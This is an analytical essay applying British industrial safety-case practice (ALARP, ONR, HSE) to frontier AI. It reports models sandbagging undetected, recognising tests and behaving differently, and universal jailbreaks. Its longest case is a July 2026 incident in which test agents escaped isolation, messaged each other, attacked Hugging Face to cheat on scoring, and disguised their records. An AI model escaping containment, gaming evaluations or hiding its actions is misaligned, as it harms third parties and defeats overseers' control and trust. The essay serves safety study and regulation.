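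An inability argument is the simplest kind. The table sketches one for the claim that a model can't give a science graduate serious help in making a known biological weapon. The details are invented for illustration.

| Step | In this example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm, the attacker and "serious help" | The model must not double a graduate's chance of success | A more skilled attacker, whom the claim does not cover |
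| Divide the attack into stages | Specialists identify the stage that defeats most people | A route that avoids that stage |
| Choose proxy tasks | Harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills | A skill that only the real attack needs |
| Set a threshold in advance | Graduates with the model succeed less than twice as often as those without it | A threshold changed to fit the result |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Testers disable refusals, add tools and allow many attempts | A user who finds a better method |
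| Infer real use from the tests | People who fail at the harmless version would fail at the real one | Better tools or further training after release |

The argument is sound only if every step is correct. If an assessor were 95% sure of each step, and the doubts were independent, the argument would have about a 74% chance of being sound.

Proxy tasks can be questions or practical work. The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Questions are easy to administer, but someone who knows the answers may lack the manual skill to do the experiment. A practical trial is closer to the real task but needs many people. Suppose 100 graduates try the harmless work with the model and 100 without it, and 8 succeed in the first group and 5 in the second. The result would be under the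 threshold, but it would be consistent with the model doing anything from halving the success rate to raising it nearly fivefold. The developer would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 5% to 10%.

Testers can easily do too little elicitation, which is AI researchers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. If a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 20, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, while a user who tries ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success. AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing a model may use, and that raising the limit changes its measured ability. A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in some tests, OpenAI's monitors did not detect the underperformance.

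The developer also chooses the threshold. Anthropic once asked whether a model could significantly help people create novel biological or chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, it now asks whether the model can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He objects that this threshold is strictly harder to reach and ignores other ways a model could help. A narrower threshold may be easier to test, but Anthropic changed a threshold that its own models have to stay below, and it called the change a clarification in one document and a revision in another.

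### When the model is able to do harm

It is getting harder to argue that the strongest models lack the ability to cause serious harm. After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI can hardly argue that the model lacks the skill for cyberattacks, so it has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI says these safeguards include training the model to refuse, running separate programs that detect abuse, and checking later for abuse and disrupting it.

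Anthropic has gone furthest in separating the model from its safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The evidence about what the model can do therefore applies to both forms, but each needs its own argument about who can use it and what would stop them from misusing it.

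It is hard to put a failure rate on such safeguards. ONR's testers can draw random emergencies because nobody chooses how a pipe breaks, but attackers choose their requests to get past the safeguards. A filter that stops 9,999 out of 10,000 typical harmful requests may fail every time against an attacker who has found wording that gets through. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

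Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 addresses the risk from the model's own aims rather than from misuse. It first argues that dangerous aims are unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one. It then cites tests of the model's behaviour. Third, it argues that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. This structure is clearer than a list of scores because readers can see that the test results can't be relied on if the model could have undermined the tests. The third claim weakens as models become more reliable, so the argument will not hold indefinitely.

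Safety engineers have begun to criticise the way AI researchers use these methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a rethink of the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". This is hard to show for frontier AI because a general-purpose model may write a school essay and then run a company's computers, whereas a reactor operates at a site with a known population and earthquake hazard.

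Developers could respond by writing a narrower case for each way of releasing a model. Buhl and colleagues already distinguish between giving customers access through a controlled connection and publishing the model for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and some of the evidence then no longer applies. In October, AISI found that leaving dangerous data out of the training of freely available protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive retraining.

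### Common practice and recognised practice

If frontier AI developers now follow similar practices, these may be the beginnings of good practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. The policies METR first compared in 2024 all set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five practices that developers use against extreme misuse: training data filtering, further training, monitoring, access controls, and pre-release testing.

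HSE would not call these shared habits good practice until a regulator had recognised them as satisfying the law. The industry's own descriptions are also modest. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, calls its contents "emerging industry practices" and a snapshot. In an earlier *Issue Brief*, the Forum described the measurement of AI safety as "relatively immature".

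Several laws and standards come closer to being recognized good practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's practices to two of them, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act, and draws on a third, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law now requires.

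| Candidate | Who stands behind it | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Each developer | The company kept its own rules |
| ISO 42001 | An international standards body | The company manages AI systematically |
| California's act | The state legislature | A large developer published a safety framework and followed it |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission | A way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |

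The EU code is the strongest candidate for good practice, because in August 2025 the Commission accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. This kind of official judgement turns a practice into good practice. But the code leaves each developer to define and justify the level of risk it will accept. The Commission has therefore recognised mainly a process, whereas the standard guard for a pillar drill has dimensions an inspector can measure. The code also has no standing under the 1974 Act.

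*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by Britain's AISI, warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially during development. AISI hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. Its recommendations could therefore become common without anyone having the authority to declare them sufficient.

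### Applying ALARP

Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. ALARP also requires a developer whose risk is tolerable to ask what more it could do. The closest legal debate about AI concerned the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that a draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, and favoured a test of reasonableness that could take costs into account. That is close to ALARP, though the British test gives extra weight to safety. The final Act requires reduction as far as "technically feasible", which appears to leave less room for considering cost.

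A cost-benefit calculation for a frontier model would have the same problem as one for a reactor. Suppose a monitoring system costs £20 million a year and would prevent one in ten attacks that could each kill 1,000 people. With HSE's value of a life and a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to install it if the yearly chance of such an attack were above about 1 in 110. A rating of "low" doesn't show whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

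Comparing precautions is more promising. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says uses significant computing power. An inspector could ask every other developer why it does not do the same, much as HSE cited the Finnish EPR's non-computerised backup. The argument is stronger still when the same company already takes the precaution elsewhere. Anthropic was already filtering other people's conversations, so it could hardly have called it impracticable to filter its contractors' conversations too.

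ALARP would also change which reasons a developer could give for not reducing a risk further. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow down its releases. A developer could count the burden that such a delay places on it, but not the model's potential to help cure diseases.

### Who has legal power in Britain

No British body can regulate a frontier model as ONR regulates a reactor. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. HSE and ONR keep their powers over workplaces and nuclear sites that use AI, but those powers apply to the employer or site operator. None of the major developers is based in Britain.

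Developers' willingness to give AISI access also depends on a foreign government. In September 2026, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. An ONR inspector who lost access to a design would not accept it, but AI developers do not need AISI's acceptance.

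Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported that Narayan appealed to developers to "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but added that the government would legislate wherever necessary. Its immediate plan is to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The changes would help protect organisations from loss of control over AI and would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

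In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British law and policy. The first is the lack of a definition of the harms and of acceptable risks. The missing measures also include a legal right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, evidence before release and a power to stop. Reporting near misses would help regulators learn what goes wrong, but a developer could still release its next model before anyone in Britain had read the evidence.

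## Whether frontier AI resembles the three cases

Even if Britain gave a regulator the power to read a frontier developer's evidence before release and to refuse it, the regulator would still have to decide what evidence to ask for. Each of the six kinds of fallback evidence worked for reactors, carbon dioxide or hydrogen because the technology met a particular condition. Where frontier AI doesn't meet that condition, that kind of evidence is worth much less.

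### Read-across and the list of differences

Engineers could use read-across because they could list how the new technology differed from the old one, and specialists could work out what each difference might change. For example, hydrogen burns faster than methane, and a reactor without dissolved boron relies more on its control rods. Some of these lists were incomplete.

Frontier developers mostly read across from their own earlier models, as Anthropic did from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5. They can list differences in size, training and test scores, but nobody can reliably predict from these how the new model's behaviour will differ. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a new way of cheating on tasks, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). A developer who relied on GPT-5.1's similarity to GPT-5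 would have missed it. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, think auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. A developer therefore has to search for differences in behaviour, and can't know when it has found them all.

Read-across works better for the computers around the model. Isolating a network or restricting passwords is much the same job whatever program the machines run, and security engineers have long done both.

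### Tests that a model can recognise

A steel pipe bursts at the same pressure whether or not anyone is measuring it. Safety tests of AI similarly assume that a model behaves the same way, or nearly so, in tests and in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption. Models may not meet it, and people don't always meet it either. For example, a resident in the Fife hydrogen trial who has covered a vent may uncover it before an expected inspection.

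In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. They used 746 records of chats and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures don't show how often a model, while working, considers whether it is being tested.

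*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found activity inside its models consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Recognising a test undermines it only if the model then behaves differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training that teaches models not to act covertly. Feakins and colleagues report that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the training also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose, and when they added such reasoning, it fell. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

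The link seems weaker in models that anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of detection and behaviour in such models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that detects tests also behaves better in them, and has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of behaviour.

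The effect could be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around the 0.5% figure but would not correct the underestimate.

Some conclusions hold even if the model recognised the test. For example, a model that carries out a cyberattack in a test is able to carry out that attack. The most doubtful conclusions are that a model rarely deceives people or rarely hides its abilities. Tests therefore provide better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

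Williams and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as often as models do in ordinary use. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was that calculator hacking would appear in 1.7 replies per 100,000. It appeared in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

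This is good evidence about common faults in ordinary chat, but much weaker evidence about the rare and severe harms that dominate a frontier safety case. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 1 reply in 33,000, and its main forecasts excluded business customers and coding agents. Williams and colleagues accept that developers still need conventional stress tests for rare dangers, and those are the tests that models recognise most easily.

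AISI is trying to make such tests more realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it collected records of its own staff's coding work with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. AISI can use these records to tell whether a model is suspicious because of the task or because of the artificial surroundings. A task that is odd in itself would look equally odd in real use, so the test could still be representative.

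### Comparison with a moving baseline

Hy4Heat could compare hydrogen with natural gas because HSE had records of people injured by natural gas. An AI developer has similar records of a model's everyday misbehaviour, which help predict how often the next model will misbehave. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was at least as accurate overall as the simulation by Williams and colleagues. The simulation was usually more accurate where the rate had changed by at least half.

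No such record exists for an engineered pandemic or a takeover of critical computer systems. If an earlier model caused neither during a few months of use, that is very little evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

Natural gas also stays the same from year to year, whereas AI developers keep replacing the model they compare against. Many assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each model were 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison might look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times as high. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example at the risk from doing the same work without AI.

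### Margins when one agent can help another

A pipeline engineer who can't predict the size of a leak can assume that everything in the pipe escapes. A frontier model has no equivalent worst case, because the harm depends on what people connect it to and how many copies they run. A developer can set an upper limit on the harm from a particular use, such as when the model can only read a library catalogue and return text. That limit no longer holds if a customer later gives the same model a company's passwords.

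A margin also includes protective layers. Suppose three independent layers each stop 99 of every 100 attempts to escape from a test environment. If an agent has to pass all three in one go, about one attempt in a million succeeds. But if it can retry each layer and keep its progress, it needs only about 300 attempts on average. Layers that would protect well against a random fault may therefore do little against an agent that searches for a way through.

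An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how this can happen. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

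A shared software service was meant to reduce the agents' direct contact with the internet, but the agents exploited its weaknesses to get online. They also used it to pass messages, so a discovery by one agent could help hundreds of others. In reliability terms, this is a common-cause failure, except that the agents were actively spreading the cause. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that companies need several overlapping, independent controls and should never assume that any one is fully robust.

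OpenAI also argues that its products are better protected than its test environment was. In a later experiment, it ran agents with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is useful evidence for the products, but a safety case would also have to cover the test environment, where OpenAI ran its most hazardous experiments with the fewest safeguards.

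### Stages that did not hold

Staged exposure requires that the hazard stay within the current stage and that the system entering the next stage be the one people tested. SGN's hydrogen trial meets the first condition because it will expose about 300 homes and engineers can shut off the gas. A reactor meets the second because its design stays fixed while inspectors assess it.

In July, an OpenAI test harmed another company, although testing is supposed to be the safest stage for a new model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the first signs had appeared two months earlier. OpenAI's own chronology shows several points at which it could have stopped.

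| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training got internet access they were not meant to have, and an internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they did not think the test had to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents found another way to the internet |
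| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to the attack and began to contain it |

The restart on 7 July was effectively a hold point, though it was not called one. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the importance of the message board. How well a hold point works depends on the information that reaches the person who can refuse permission. ONR tries to ensure that this person is well informed by requiring the applicant to answer each serious question before the project continues.

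The model also changed during training. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during part of one training run. Some had earned rewards for doing so, which reinforced the behavior. A safety test early in that run would have made the model look better behaved than it was by the end.

Staged exposure should work better after training, because a developer can leave a finished model unchanged and release it to a few customers first. The developer can learn about common faults this way, as SGN can learn about blocked vents. For training and testing, the developer first needs containment that has withstood escape attempts by models at least as capable as the one inside.

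### Outsiders with six days

Independent reviewers need enough expertise to find a mistake and enough access to look for it. ONR lacked some of the expertise to assess the AP1000's walls, so it hired specialists. Frontier AI has capable outside reviewers too, but developers decide what those reviewers may see.

METR had better access than most investigators when it examined the July incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 records of agents' work, and later another 1,196, some of them duplicates. METR revised its report considerably because of the extra records, so its earlier conclusions had depended on what OpenAI chose to provide.

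The investigators could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important without disclosure. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training, both of which an ALARP case would need to cover. Before agreeing to these terms, METR had called for fuller investigations that would also look for root causes. These would need deep access and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

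METR also had far more material than three people could read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. METR warned that these agents, which ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, were often unreliable. It also found that more than 7% of the records contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. Accident investigators are used to faulty records, but not to equipment that can deliberately tamper with them.

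### The conditions side by side

| Kind of evidence | Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-across | Known differences | For computer security, but not for behaviour |
| First-principles tests | Same behaviour in test and use | Partly, for common faults in chat |
| Comparison | Predecessor with accident data | For everyday faults only |
| Margins and layers | Bounded hazard, independent layers | Only in tightly limited uses |
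| Staged exposure | Containment, fixed design | Better after training than during it |
| Independent confirmation | Access and expertise | Expertise mostly, access only by consent |

The evidence is generally best for frequent, minor faults in a finished model and worst for rare, severe harm from a model still in training.

### Where the resemblance holds

The older cases did not start with everything in place either. HSE required bidders for public money to prepare their safety demonstrations as if carbon dioxide were legally a dangerous pipeline fluid, long before the law classified it as one. A government could do the same for AI now by requiring a safety case from any developer that wants a public contract.

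Reactor software is the closest match, because nobody can calculate its failure rate either. ONR capped the reliability that anyone may claim for it, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. A regulator could similarly refuse to credit an AI monitor with catching more than, say, 90% of dangerous actions until the developer had much stronger evidence. The developer would then have to provide the remaining protection in other ways, such as by denying the model internet access.

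Such a limit is useful because people can act on a finding that the evidence is insufficient. When inspectors doubted the EPR's software claims, the reactor gained a backup that did not use computers. When an offshore operator couldn't rule out a catastrophic fire, it shut the platform down. On 25 July, OpenAI similarly stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. None of these remedies required anyone to calculate the exact risk.

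Unlike reactor software, a frontier AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A shutdown program that receives the same readings from the same starting state gives the same response, whether the readings come from a test rig or a reactor. ONR's limits on what anyone may claim would therefore transfer to AI more easily than its testing methods.

### Arguments over ALARP

Feakins and colleagues argue that ALARP helps with a problem specific to frontier AI. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, multiplying that chance by the severity would seem to give an infinite risk, and no calculation could then distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Under ALARP, an inspector considers whether the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and can often decide this without a precise estimate of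 the risk.

Their account leaves out the upper boundary of HSE's framework. A developer would need at least a rough reason to believe that its model is not in the unacceptable region, where an ALARP argument can't justify the risk. Experts disagree so much about the risk of a global catastrophe that giving that reason may be the hardest part of the case.

Critics object more broadly that a list of precautions comes from an account of how the harm would happen. Without that account, they argue, "reasonably practicable" can end up meaning whatever developers already do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) finds that developers set their own tolerance for risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, when in principle regulators should set it through a democratic process. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster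 on the current course, asks developers to put numbers on their beliefs so that others can criticise them. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* predicts that those beliefs would prove poorly justified.

Feakins and colleagues share some of this concern. They criticise safety cases that treat a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that a successful test is only part of the evidence. They also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the settled standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

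The July incident helps show when each side is right. By late May, OpenAI had direct evidence that agents could get out through the shared service. From then on, the hazard was reasonably foreseeable, and an inspector could have listed precautions without knowing how likely it was. One was to stop giving many agents the same password, which OpenAI did within two days of shutting the service down in July. Another was to remove the impossible tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Neither precaution looks grossly disproportionate to the harm.

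An ALARP argument would have been much less useful before May, because apparently nobody at OpenAI expected agents to organise themselves in this way. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for dangers that have not yet shown any warning signs. HSE's remedies for ignorance and missing evidence are wide consultation and precautionary scenarios. Both are compatible with ALARP, but someone other than the developer has to be able to insist on them. A company that applies the test to itself decides which scenarios are credible, what the precautions cost and when the cost is too high.

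### Narrower uses

Many of these difficulties are smaller when a model does one job in one place. HSE already requires a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect workplace health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Its scientists have begun to adapt traditional risk assessment methods. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) looks at how to extend them to autonomous industrial systems, though the views in it are not HSE policy.

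A chemical plant that uses a model to predict which pumps need repair could meet all six conditions. The operator can freeze the model and test it on past readings, which the model cannot distinguish from live ones. The plant has records of how often its existing inspections missed a fault. Its safety case already covers the worst accident, and ordinary pressure relief valves limit the damage if the model is wrong. The operator can also run the model for a year without acting on its predictions.

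For engineering models of this kind, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a quantitative comparison of the expected harm from wrong outputs with the benefits. Suppose 40 pump faults develop in a year. Inspections miss 5% of them, or two a year, and the model misses 2%, or about one every 15 months. The operator still can't necessarily drop the inspections. If the two methods made independent mistakes, using both would miss only one fault every 25 years on average. The operator would have to keep both unless the cost of the inspections was grossly disproportionate to that improvement.

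Guidance for such uses is also starting to appear. *The application of artificial intelligence in functional safety*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), covers good practice for specifying AI in safety systems. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) covers only machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, proposes one approach for both narrow and frontier systems, with effort in proportion to the risk.

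A company could also gain some of the same advantages by putting a frontier model in a narrow job. It could limit the model's tools, check its answers with conventional equipment and refuse updates until it had repeated its tests. It would still depend on the developer for information about how the model was trained, and the developer might withdraw the old version before the company had finished testing the new one. The company could show that the pumps were safe, but its safety case would cover only its own site and would not reduce the risk from the developer's next training run.
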